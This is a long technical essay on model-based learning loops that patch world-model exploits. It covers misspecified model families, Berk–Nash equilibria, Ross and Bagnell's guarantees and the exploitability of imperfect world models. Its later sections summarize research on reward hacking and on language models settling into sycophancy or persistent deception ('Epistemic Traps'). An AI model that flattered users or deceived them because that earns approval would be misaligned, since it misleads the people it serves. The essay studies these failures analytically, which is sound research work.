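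In another example from the same paper, the true reward is simple, but Dong and colleagues prove that the number of rounds of patching grows exponentially with d. That reward is ⟨x, θ₁⟩/64, which is never more than 1/64. The family also contains models that add a bump of reward, worth up to 1/32, around some other direction. In about half of all directions, a model with a bump there predicts at least 1/32, so an optimistic planner sends the robot in one of those directions. The robot earns at most 1/64, which rules out only the bumps near that direction.

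An engineer who prefers the simplest model that fits the data would correctly stop after about d tests if there were no bump, but would also stop then if there were one, and so miss it.

The difficulty comes from the flat part of the neuron's output, where a test gives almost no information. If the output rises at least slightly everywhere, Li and colleagues' upper limit is again roughly proportional to d times the squared ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest. That protection disappears in larger networks because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a two-layer network can build a flat neuron out of sloping ones.

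One proposal is to settle for a policy that no small change improves. The algorithm alternates between refitting the model and maximizing the predicted reward, and the model has to predict the reward's slope and curvature well. The number of tests then depends on the complexity of the model family, not on the number of action dimensions. In the search for θ, however, almost every direction lies on a flat plateau where no small change helps, so the guarantee is of little use there.

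These are worst cases. Most physical motion varies more smoothly than this reward, but passwords and rare software faults do have this shape. For such families, an optimistic loop may not reach agreement in any practical time. A loop that plans with the simplest well-fitting model may reach agreement quickly, but without identifying the true model and with large exploits left.

### Data that never separate two models

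Even a family with two unknown numbers can defeat the loop if the robot always behaves in the same way. Suppose the robot follows a painted line, and x is its distance from the line in centimetres. The controller steers by u = −0.4x, and the true rule is

next x = 1.0x + 0.5u.

The distance therefore shrinks from x to 0.8x at every step. A model with next x = 0.88x + 0.2u also predicts 0.8x under this controller. If the family contains every rule of the form ax + bu, the problem is realizable, but the data determine only the combination a − 0.4b, so more steps under this controller would not separate the two models.

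Suppose the engineers ask for a faster correction. In the wrong model, the optimizer finds u = −4.4x, which should bring the robot back to the line in one step. In reality the next distance is x − 2.2x = −1.2x, so at every step the robot overshoots the line and ends up 20% farther away on the other side. One run of this controller would distinguish the two models, but nobody runs it until the task changes. Until then, the wrong model's predictions match all the data, so the data can't identify the true model, and the severe exploit goes undetected.

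Control engineers avoid this by requiring persistent excitation, meaning the inputs must keep exciting every mode of the system. For the line-following robot, write each observation as a pair z = (x, u) and sum the matrices zzᵀ over a stretch of time. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum measures how much information the data contain about the least-tested combination of x and u. Persistent excitation requires this eigenvalue to stay above a fixed positive number in every stretch of a given length. Under the original controller, every z is a multiple of (1, −0.4), so the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

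The usual remedy is to add a small random input to the steering. If random disturbances move the robot by about 1 cm per step and the added input has a typical size of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 1/(0.1√n) after n steps, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. A larger input would improve the estimate faster but make the robot wobble more.

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to robots trained in simulators. Its theory assumes that some policy in the simulator can reach every direction of a set of features describing states and actions, a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of the same kind of matrix. The paper argues that a policy trained to solve a task in the simulator may fail in reality and gather too little useful data to learn from. Exploring is often easier than solving the task,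 because touching an object in various ways takes less precision than moving it to a target. In a puck-pushing task on a real robot arm, policies trained to explore led to a solution in all six trials, while direct transfer from the simulator failed in all six. This is one small experiment, but it supports collecting data for coverage as well as for reward.

### Errors that only a disaster reveals

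Jiang's algorithms need each trial to start afresh, as it does in his grid after the agent hits the wall. With three state-action pairs that the model gets wrong, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the algorithm that needs less data collects on the order of 76,000 observations of a pair, ignoring constants, before deciding whether the model is wrong about it. If the pair is a step off the edge of a loading dock, collecting them would take tens of thousands of falls.

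Suppose the robot can carry a heavy load over a ramp that might collapse. The value is 60 if it avoids the ramp, 70 if it crosses safely, and 0 if the ramp collapses and destroys it. Two models disagree only about whether the ramp will hold. An optimistic planner uses the ramp because one of the models predicts 70. A planner that weighs the models by probability uses it whenever the chance of a collapse is below one in seven. If the robot tries 20 untested plans, each with an independent 5% chance of wrecking it, its chance of surviving all of them is 36%.

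If the engineers forbid the ramp, they can never tell from the data which of the two models is correct. If the robot tries the ramp and the ramp collapses, the data identify the correct model, but the robot is destroyed and can't use the result. Patching then stops without the predicted and actual returns agreeing, since the model predicted 70 and the robot earned nothing more.

The robot has a way out if some harmless test gives different results under the two models. Suppose the ramp can bear between 50 and 200 kg, and it sags by 10 mm just before it breaks and proportionally less under lighter loads. A 40 kg load is safe in every model on the list. It makes the weakest ramp sag by 8 mm and the strongest by 2 mm, so measuring the sag shows how strong the ramp is. In general, the robot should run only plans that every remaining model predicts to be safe. As the data rule out models, more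 plans become permissible. Realizability also matters for safety here, because the rule protects the robot only if the true model is on the list.

The rule can also leave the loop stuck. If the family includes brittle ramps that sag no more than strong ones before they snap, the engineers can't tell the two apart using light loads. They then need a new kind of observation, such as an X-ray of the steel.

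### No sign that the last exploit is gone

Engineers can count the models left in a finite family, but an infinite family may not allow such a count. In the search for θ, even a long run of tests with zero reward is weak evidence that no reward exists when there are many dimensions, because the tests cover so few of the directions. A million such tests cover at most 1.4% of the directions in 20 dimensions and about one part in 7.5 × 10¹² in 50 dimensions.

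If engineers draw 1,000 plans at random from a fixed pool and none is an exploit, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the plans in the pool are exploits. But that bound doesn't cover the plans an optimizer picks, because its search favours plans that the model overrates. Changing the task or strengthening the optimizer also changes which plans it picks. Superhuman Go programs have lost to new attacks even after retraining against the known ones.

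The Bayesian limit on the number of surprises depends on the prior weight of the true model, so the engineers may be unable to calculate it. Suppose the family is an infinite list of models, numbered from 1, and model k has prior weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 99% confidence, the loop has at most about 300,000 bad rounds if model one million is true. If model 10¹⁰⁰ is true, the limit is 3.8 million. Patching ends whichever model on the list is true, but the engineers don't know which one that is, and no single limit covers them all.

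Engineers can still check whether the model's prediction matches the result, but how much a match proves depends on how they chose the model. Under Jiang's condition, a plan that achieves the reward the model predicted must be close to the best. When engineers plan with the likeliest model, the prediction may match only because the simulator has the unlocked door locked. Optimistic planning makes a match informative, but it can require many tests. If the family is the single neuron in 20 dimensions and the true reward is zero everywhere, an optimistic planner needs at least 72 million tests before its prediction matches the reward the robot gets.

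## If the truth lies outside the family, what does each new fix do?

If the true dynamics are missing from the engineers' list of 1,000 deterministic models, the elimination procedure may cross off every model. An empty list would prove that the family is misspecified. The likelihood rule for random outcomes gives no such sign, because some model on the list always has the highest likelihood, however badly it predicts.

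Engineers who only refit after each patch get no warning either, because the fitting procedure always returns the best model in the family for the data collected so far, and each patch changes those data.

### Where the fit settles

Suppose for now that the data come from a fixed source, whatever the robot does. As observations accumulate, the likeliest model approaches the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. This is the average, over outcomes drawn from the truth, of

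log(true probability of the outcome / model's probability of the outcome),

and it is zero only if the model and the truth agree. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), sketches the argument. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White showed that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the family doesn't contain the truth.

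On the half-wet floor, where running topples the robot with probability 0.02 on wet tiles and 0 on dry ones, the single fall rate p = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 0.0070 per running step, compared with 0.0089 for p = 0.005. After 10,000 running steps, this difference typically makes the data more than 100 million times as probable under p = 0.01, so the engineers become nearly certain of a model that is wrong about every tile.

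Bayesian learning behaves in much the same way, with one complication. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the learner's beliefs end up confined to a set of models, but that the set may contain more than one and the beliefs need not settle on any of them. For example, if a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the only two models give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75, each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three. The odds follow a random walk, so the favoured model keeps changing forever, even though the coin stays the same. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which beliefs do concentrate around a single closest model, and how fast.

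They also found that some misspecification does little harm. A learner can still recover an unknown curve when it wrongly assumes that the measurement errors are normally distributed. So a family that lacks the exact truth can still get the part a planner needs right.

On the half-wet floor the error matters, but it may not show in the data. If wet and dry tiles come in random order and nobody records which is which, the falls look exactly like those of a robot with p = 0.01 everywhere, so no test on those data can reveal the error. It appears only when the robot runs on a different mix of tiles, which a new policy may cause.

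### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the robot carries an open tray of loose parts at a speed a between 0 and 1, where 1 is full speed. It moves more parts at higher speeds but also spills more, and its payoff is a − a². The best speed is 0.5, which earns 0.25. Standing still and going at full speed both earn 0.

The engineers fit a straight line to the payoff by least squares, starting with one measurement at speed 0 and one at 0.5. In each round they run the speed with the highest predicted payoff, test 0.5 once more for exploration, and refit the line to all the data.

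The first line, 0.5a, is exact at both measured speeds but predicts a payoff of 0.5 at full speed, where the robot earns 0. With that result and the extra test added, the best line is flat at 0.125. The patch reduces the error at full speed from 0.5 to 0.125 but introduces errors of 0.125 at speeds 0 and 0.5, where the old line was exact.

| Round | Speed with the best prediction | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
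|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (tie) | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (tie) | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 (tie) | 0.125 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.144 | 0 |

Each failure at one end of the range tilts the line towards the other end. Half of the data always come from speed 0.5, where the payoff is 0.25, and the rest have a payoff of 0. The average payoff is therefore always 0.125, and the predictions settle there because a least-squares line always passes through the average of its data. The engineers measure 0.25 at speed 0.5 every time, but the robot earns nothing in any round because a straight line cannot peak in the middle.

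Patching never makes the prediction match the result here, since the prediction stays at 0.125 and the result at 0. It does end if ending means leaving no exploit above a given tolerance. The line's prediction for speed 0 exceeds its prediction for speed 0.5 by 0.044 in round 3, 0.026 in round 5, and 0.018 in round 7, and this gap eventually falls below any tolerance. The robot still loses 0.25 every round, because an optimizer picks the speed with the higher prediction, however small the gap.

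A flat line predicts the same payoff at every speed, and in the table ties go to full speed. If the engineers broke ties in favour of 0.5 instead, the robot would stay there from round 2 on and the predicted payoff would climb towards 0.25. But any noise in the measurements would tilt the line slightly and send the robot back to one end of the speed range.

Without the exploration tests, the loop looks more successful. The single early measurement at speed 0.5 has less influence each round, and after a hundred rounds the line predicts about 0.0025 everywhere. The robot earns 0, so the engineers see the prediction nearly match the result, even though the robot still misses a payoff of 0.25.

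If the engineers use quadratic curves instead of lines, the family contains the truth. Many quadratics pass through the two starting measurements. Unless the curve is already the true one, its best speed is one the engineers haven't measured. Measuring a third speed leaves only one quadratic, a − a², so the loop finds at most one exploit and then earns 0.25 forever.

### Learners whose data depend on what they do

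Economists have studied the same loop in people and firms. The learner in Nyarko (1991), *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, is a monopolist. According to *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), he tries to estimate how steeply demand falls with price, but his prior rules out the true slope. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) work through a numerical version in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*.

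The monopolist can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so his average revenue is 68 or 20 and he should always charge 2. He believes average sales follow a line, A − B × price. The line 42 − 4 × price gives the correct average sales at both prices, but he considers only values of A from 33 to 40 and of B from 3 to 3.5.

| Source of the data | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
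|---|---|---|---|
| Price 2 only | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Price 10 only | 37 − 3.5 × price, among others | 60 | 20 |
| Truth | 42 − 4 × price | 68 | 20 |

If he always charges 2, his model is exactly right about that price, but it predicts revenue of 100 at the high price. He switches, earns 20, and refits. If he always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts higher revenue at the low price, so he switches back. Esponda and Pouzo report that Nyarko proved, for a special case of this problem, that no single price is a steady state.

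The share of periods in which he charges each price can settle, however. When the low price has made up less than 35/36 of his history, the best-fitting line predicts more revenue at the low price. Above that share, it predicts more at the high one. So he ends up charging 10 about once in 36 periods, with a fitted line of 40 − (10/3) × price that predicts a revenue of 66.7 at both prices. His actual revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, which also averages 66.7 across all periods. An engineer who checked only average returns would find no error, even though the model is wrong about both prices.

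The endless cycle costs the monopolist about 2% of his best possible revenue, while the robot with the tray loses everything it could have earned. So the engineers can't work out how much they will lose just from knowing that patching never ends.

Esponda and Pouzo call the resting point of such a process a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A policy is in equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on the models in the family that best fit the data the policy itself produces, with fit measured by KL divergence. They prove that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one equilibrium, though it may mix actions, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives the same definition for Markov decision processes, where the fit depends on how often the policy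 visits each state and takes each action.

If the family contains the truth and the data determine its predictions for every action, each equilibrium is a truly optimal policy. If the family contains the truth but the data don't settle what untried actions would do, the agent may settle on a poor policy, like the robot that always took the main aisle. Engineers can fix that by trying more actions. Esponda and Pouzo point out that when the problem is misspecified, meaning the family doesn't contain the truth, beliefs can stay wrong and depend on the agent's own behaviour even if it keeps experimenting. The random steering input that identified the line-following robot's dynamics would not have identified them if they had been outside the family.

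Some wrong families still lead to the right decision. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a tax that rises faster than income. Suppose the tax on an income x is 0.1x² and earning x costs 0.15x² in effort. After tax and effort the worker has x − 0.25x², which is highest at x = 2. A worker who believes that everyone pays a fixed percentage learns the average rate, 0.1x, and treats it as the rate on the next unit earned. He settles at x = 2.5 and works too much. A worker who believes in a straight-line tax with an intercept learns the slope at his own income, 0.2x, and settles at x = 2. His model is also wrong, but it gives the correct tax on a little more work, which is the only thing about the tax that his decision depends on.

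The data the monopolist collects at either price make the other price look better. When an action's data instead make that same action look better, the loop can settle on more than one action. Suppose the robot can take route A, which has an average reward of 50, or route B, which has an average reward of 70. The family has two models.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50 | 70 |
| Model 1 | 55 | 40 |
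| Model 2 | 20 | 65 |

Route A is the best choice under model 1, and model 1 fits data from route A better than model 2 does. The same is true of route B and model 2. A robot that starts with model 1 therefore takes route A forever, even though route B is better. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies this situation for Thompson sampling, a method that draws a model at random from the current beliefs and acts on it. The paper shows that both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria and that the learner reaches one of them at random, with probabilities that can be calculated. Two teams with the same robot, model family and method could therefore finish with different policies.

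Results about when the loop settles are still partial. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for problems with continuous actions in which a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the long-run outcome depends on how often the agent has taken each action, and use a generalized differential equation to describe how those frequencies evolve. The monopolist's share of 35/36 is a resting point of these frequencies, and a search for a single price that he charges forever would miss it.

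### The same idea applied to AI agents

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. An agent in its framework has a limited set of models of how its environment responds. It fits them to the feedback its own actions produce, then chooses the action that is best under the fitted model. One example is a language model that can't distinguish user approval from correctness. Agreeing with users who are wrong earns it approval, which then confirms the model of its environment that made agreeing look right.

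The framework uses a weaker notion than equilibrium, because learning may never settle. It starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that aren't optimal under any model that best fits data from the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every action a learner keeps returning to survives this process. In the monopolist's problem, both prices survive, since data from each make the other look best. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all the surviving actions are safe.

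They predict that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, either becomes stable or alternates with honest answers, depending on the rewards. They also predict that deception can persist however large the real penalties are, if the agent's family contains no model in which honesty is the better choice. They tested six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and report that the patterns of safe and unsafe behaviour match these predictions. They propose changing the set of models that the agent can represent, which they call subjective model engineering.

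The theorem assumes a learner whose beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models and whose actions become optimal given those beliefs. Nobody has shown that large language models learn this way, so a match between predicted and observed behaviour is weaker support than it would be for a Bayesian agent. Xu and colleagues also offer a practical test for misspecification, which is to look for an action that no model in the family fits, but this test can miss misspecified families. For any single speed, some straight line predicts the tray robot's payoff exactly, and for either price some line predicts the monopolist's sales. Both families would pass the test, although no single line in either family fits all the actions.

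### What the loop can still guarantee

Ross and Bagnell found a guarantee that covers both the tray robot, which fails completely, and the monopolist, who does almost as well as possible. It applies to their loop, which draws half of its data from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution. After N rounds, the engineers use the policy that performed best, or pick one of the N policies at random at the start of each run.

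Ross and Bagnell adapted the loop from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. In terms of rewards, their main theorem says that for any comparison policy π′,

value of the best policy found ≥ value of π′ − planning error − c·H·(ε_mdl + ε_rgt).

The planning error is how far the computed policies fall short of π′ in the fitted models. The factor c is the largest ratio of how often π′ visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the exploration data. H is γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the difference between the highest and lowest one-step rewards.

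The term ε_mdl is the modelling error over all the data the loop has gathered. Ross and Bagnell measure it by summing the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state, which gives twice the misplaced probability. The term ε_rgt, called regret, is the extra prediction error from choosing each model before seeing the next batch. It shrinks to zero as N grows, typically like 1/√N, if the engineers update the model with a no-regret method. For many model families, refitting to all the data with a mild penalty on extreme parameters is a no-regret method.

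With perfect planning and many rounds, the only term left is c·H·ε_mdl, which is the loop's error floor. For C = 1, H is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

The tray robot shows why the bound holds. Its payoff can fall short of the best by at most the line's error at the speed the robot runs plus the line's error at the best speed. Half of the data come from each speed, so that sum is at most twice the average error over the data. The average error is 0.125 and the robot loses twice that, 0.25, so the bound is exact for straight lines and this payoff.

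The floor is usually a loose bound on the actual loss. Suppose the warehouse robot can see whether the next tile is wet or dry, each with an even chance, but every model in the engineers' family still has a single fall rate p. With γ = 0.99, the best policy runs on dry tiles and walks on wet ones, which is worth 80. The exploration data cover running and walking on both surfaces equally, so the fitted p is about 0.01, and the optimizer returns the policy that always walks, worth 60. Only the running steps have any error, 0.02 each, and they make up a quarter of the data, so ε_mdl is 0.005. The best policy runs on dry tiles half of the time and the exploration data do so a quarter of the time, so c is 2. The floor is therefore 2 × 9,900 × 0.005 = 99, while the actual loss is 20. The engineers can't infer the size of the loss from the floor, and whether an optimizer can exploit an error of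 a given size is a separate question.

Engineers also can't compute this floor directly, because they see sampled outcomes and not probabilities. Another version of the theorem replaces the modelling error with √(2 × KL), where KL is the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes. This version is valid but often weaker. For running steps on the half-wet floor, the KL divergence of 0.0070 gives a value of 0.12, six times the modelling error of 0.02.

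The theorem covers the best policy in the sequence, or one chosen at random from it, but not the last one. Ross and Bagnell show that the last policy does about as well only if the situations that successive policies visit settle down. They don't guarantee this, and it doesn't happen with the tray robot, which keeps switching between standing still and full speed.

The main change from earlier practice is the even split between exploration data and data from the current policy, which matters in the misspecified case. Without it, a model can fit the growing data from its own policies well and the few exploration points poorly, as the line did when the engineers stopped testing speed 0.5. The average error on the data then went to zero while the loss stayed at 0.25, so a low modelling error is little evidence of a good policy if the data no longer cover the good policies.

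### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. The simulator served as the real system, and the model families were linear. In one task, the helicopter had to hover under random forces. In a harder task, the nose-in funnel, it had to fly four circles of radius 5 with its nose pointing at the centre.

Ross and Bagnell compared their loop with the single-batch method, running each experiment 20 times. Both methods used three kinds of exploration data, which were points near the desired path with some noise, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with noise added to the controls. A third method, from Abbeel and Ng's earlier work, used the expert only in the first round and its own policies afterwards.

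For hovering, each round added 100 transitions. In one version the controls took effect immediately, and in the other they took effect one time step (a twentieth of a second) late. The state didn't include the previous control, so no model in the family could represent the delay. The loop ran for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 with it.

In both versions the loop learned faster than the single-batch method and reached a better policy with every kind of exploration data. The single-batch method did well with only one of the three kinds in each version. The loop eventually did better than the expert controller, which used a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hovering position. Under strong noise and delay, the expert often drifted into states far from hovering, where its approximation was poor. The loop instead fitted its linear model to the states that its own policies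 visited. The best model in the family depends on the data, and this dependence trapped the tray robot but helped here, probably because hovering keeps the helicopter in a small region that a linear model describes fairly well.

Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of exploration data after the first round. The ranking was the same on the funnel. With 500 transitions in each of 100 rounds and a separate linear model for every moment of the manoeuvre, the loop performed well with all three kinds of exploration data, whereas the controller from the initial model had failed to fly the manoeuvre.

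These experiments show that a family without the true dynamics can be good enough for a task, but they cover only two tasks in one simulator, and the experimenters chose both tasks. Hovering and circling also reward staying near a known path. An optimizer with a freer objective, such as covering the most distance, would be more likely to leave the region where the linear model works.

### A good policy or a better family

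Ross and Bagnell conclude that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the family has low error on the combined data, in which case the engineers need a better family. This doesn't hold for the single-batch method, whose model can fit its data well and still produce a bad policy.

The theorem supports this conclusion only if the planner solves each model well and the exploration data cover what a good policy does. "Low error" also has to mean low compared with 1/(c·H). In the warehouse with γ = 0.99 and c = 2, a guarantee to within 5 points out of 100 requires a modelling error below 0.00025. A family with ten times that error could still look excellent by ordinary standards.

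For deterministic systems, the engineers can measure the error directly by counting wrong predictions. The tray robot's line misses every measurement by about 0.125, which is plain evidence against straight lines. When outcomes are random, some prediction error is unavoidable, and the engineers don't know how much. On the half-wet floor, the best single fall rate has an average log loss of 0.056 per running step, while the true dynamics would have a loss of 0.049. The engineers can't tell from the 0.056 alone that a lower loss is possible. They find that out only when they fit a family with separate fall rates for wet and dry tiles.

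## Can a strong enough optimizer always find an error that remains?

If a world model has an error floor, it seems that a strong enough optimizer can always find something to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a version of this claim, that on a rich set of policies nearly every wrong model ranks some pair in the wrong order. How much a reversal matters depends on its size and on whether a search for the highest score would ever pick the overrated policy.

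### Two policies in the wrong order

Take again the robot that can see the tiles of the half-wet floor, where its fall rate is 0.02 on wet tiles and 0 on dry ones, while the fitted model has 0.01 for both. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability w of running on a wet tile and the probability d of running on a dry one. With γ = 0.99, its value in reality is

(0.6 + 0.2(w + d)) / (0.01 + 0.0099w).

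In the model, 0.00495(w + d) takes the place of 0.0099w.

| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run on dry tiles only | 80 | 53.5 |
| Always walk | 60 | 60 |
| Always run | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Run on wet tiles only | 40.2 | 53.5 |

In the model, always walking scores 6.5 higher than running only on dry tiles, but in reality it scores 20 lower. This pair of policies is therefore an exploit at every tolerance below 6.5.

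The theorem applies to any problem with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Such a set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own. All the combinations of w and d between 0 and 1 form such a set, but the four policies in the table don't.

On such a set, if a model differs from reality, one of three things must be true: the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, the model or reality gives every policy the same value, or the model reverses the order of at least one pair. The theorem rules out a model that treats only some unequal policies as equal and never reverses a pair.

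### Why small changes to a policy are enough

Solving a system of linear equations, one per state, gives a policy's value. The value is therefore always a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, as in the formula for the robot. This ratio has a gradient, the direction of change in the probabilities that raises the value fastest.

At w = d = 0.5, the policy's value is 53.5 in both the model and reality, but the gradients differ. In reality, the value changes by −22.1 per unit of w and +13.4 per unit of d. In the model, it changes by −4.3 per unit of either. Increasing d by 0.01 therefore raises the true value by about 0.13 and lowers the model's value by about 0.04. The policies before and after this step form a reversed pair, even though the model's value for the first one is exactly right.

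The proof shows that something like this happens unless the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. If they point in different directions at some policy, a small change there raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions are exactly opposite, a step along either gradient does so. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, they must do so across the whole policy space, because the values are ratios of polynomials. All the policies with a given true value form a connected set, and moving within that set never changes the model's value. The model's value is then an increasing function of the true value, so the two rankings agree.

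The result still holds if the optimizer may consider only policies within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. The first restriction does limit the damage, because if both policies in a reversed pair score within one point of the best in reality, choosing the wrong one loses at most one point.

### The link to reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved the corresponding result for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates it. Two reward functions are hackable if, in the same environment, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two reward functions that rank the policies differently are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

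Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. The value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the newer proof uses gradients and covers both cases. For every exploit of a world model, there is also a wrong reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies under the true dynamics. The converse is false, because if the rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two policies but an error in the dynamics can't.

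The two problems also differ when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that there is then always a coarser reward function that never reverses the ranking of two policies. Their proof needed the policies' visit counts not to all lie on one line, a condition the newer paper adds. For dynamics there is no such guarantee. The newer paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one earns it some of the time and one never earns it. They rank in that order under every possible transition rule, so no coarser model exists, but no model of this task can be exploited either.

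An engineer choosing from a short list of policies can be safe with a wrong model. The closest true values in the table are 60 and 50.3, so a model ranks all four policies correctly if each of its estimates is within 4.8 of the true value. This protection disappears as the list grows. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, all with values between 0 and 100, so at least two of those values differ by less than 10⁻²⁸.

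### Any wrong model, realizable or not

The theorem does not depend on misspecification. Suppose the engineers switch to a family with separate fall rates for wet and dry tiles, and their data give estimates of 0.0201 and 0.0001. The family now contains the true model, but the fitted model is slightly wrong, so it still ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

The two families differ in how large the reversals can remain. In the realizable family, with a one-step error of 0.0001, the simulation lemma rules out any reversal larger than 0.98, and a hundred times as much data would typically lower that limit to about 0.1. In the misspecified family, the reversal of 6.5 remains as long as the fitted rate stays near 0.01. If exploits of any size count, an optimizer can always find one in either family, and misspecification adds only that the error persists.

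The theorem also does not show whether the policy the model ranks highest is a good one. It does not apply to a wrong model that ranks every policy correctly, as the model with the fitted rate of 0.009 did in the original warehouse. The proof does not cover problems with continuous states or hidden information.

### How accurate a model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the sharpened form of the simulation lemma into a limit on planning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest one-step error is δ, no reversal larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

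H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls this the safe horizon. For ε = 1 it simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. For an effective horizon of 100 to be safe, 1/√δ must be at least 99, so the one-step error δ can be at most 1/99², or 1/9,801.

| Effective horizon | Discount factor | Largest one-step error that rules out reversals above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1/81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1/9,801 |
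| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1/998,001 |

For a tabular model with 1,000 state-action pairs and 100 possible next states, the middle row requires about 5 billion samples per pair, based on the earlier estimate that the error after n samples is 7.4/√n.

No formula can give a tighter limit for the worst case. Suppose the robot has two ways of running, one that is perfectly safe and one that topples it with probability 0.01 at each step, and the model has them swapped. At a horizon of 100, the safe gait is really worth 100 and the risky one 50.3, and the model reverses these values. The risky gait therefore looks better by 49.7 in the model but is worse by 49.7 in reality, and both gaps are exactly the limit for an error of 0.01.

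Most errors do less than that. The paper compares pairs of transition rules with γ = 0.9, where values lie between 0 and 10. One pair with a one-step error δ of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while another with a smaller error of 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula's limits for these pairs are 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. δ by itself is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a model is.

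Engineers who can't reduce δ could plan over a shorter horizon, which Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis recommended in 2015 for when data are scarce. For the single fall rate, δ is 0.01 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 11, so planning with γ = 0.9 rules out reversals above 1. But at that horizon, always running is worth 9.2, running on dry tiles only is worth 8 and walking is worth 6, in reality as well, so the optimizer returns the policy that always runs. If the robot's work really has a horizon of 100, the shorter horizon has removed the large reversals by changing the task, and the robot earns 50.3 with that policy when it could earn 80.

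### Errors that flatter a plan

A reversed pair does harm only if it changes what the optimizer returns. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, split the loss from planning in a wrong model into three parts:

1. how far the model underrates the truly best policy;
2. the model's score for that policy minus its score for the policy it ranks first, which is never above zero;
3. how far the model overrates the policy it ranks first.

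For the robot that can see the tiles, the parts are 26.5, −6.5 and 0, which add up to the loss of 20. The model is exactly right about walking, the policy it ranks first, and the loss comes entirely from underrating the better policy. A stronger optimizer wouldn't expose this error, because it would only be more certain to return walking.

Errors in a plan's favour behave differently, because a search for the highest score selects for them. Suppose that plans' true values and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 above average, while its true value is about 2.3 above average. Among a million plans, these figures rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. The stronger search selects a plan with a larger error, but the plan is also better.

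That changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose the model mistakenly adds 20 points to one plan in every 100,000. A search of 1,000 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. A search of a million plans finds about ten and returns the highest-scoring one, whose true value is only about 1.1 above average. The stronger optimizer therefore does worse than the weaker one. Whether more search hurts depends on how the errors are distributed, which can't be determined from a floor on the average error. Patching the ten plans would fix this if the model family can represent the correction. If it can't, the refit may shift the error to other plans, as it did with the tray robot's straight line.

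### Wrong models that do no harm

Some errors never affect any decision. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes a world where a television plays static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the full scene badly but gives every policy its correct value.

Suppose the warehouse contains such a television, with 1,000 pixels that turn black or white at random at every step, and every model in the family shows a black screen. The family is then misspecified, and its one-step error is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, almost the largest possible value of 1. With an error of 1, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2. A model with the right fall rate still ranks all the robot's policies correctly at any horizon.

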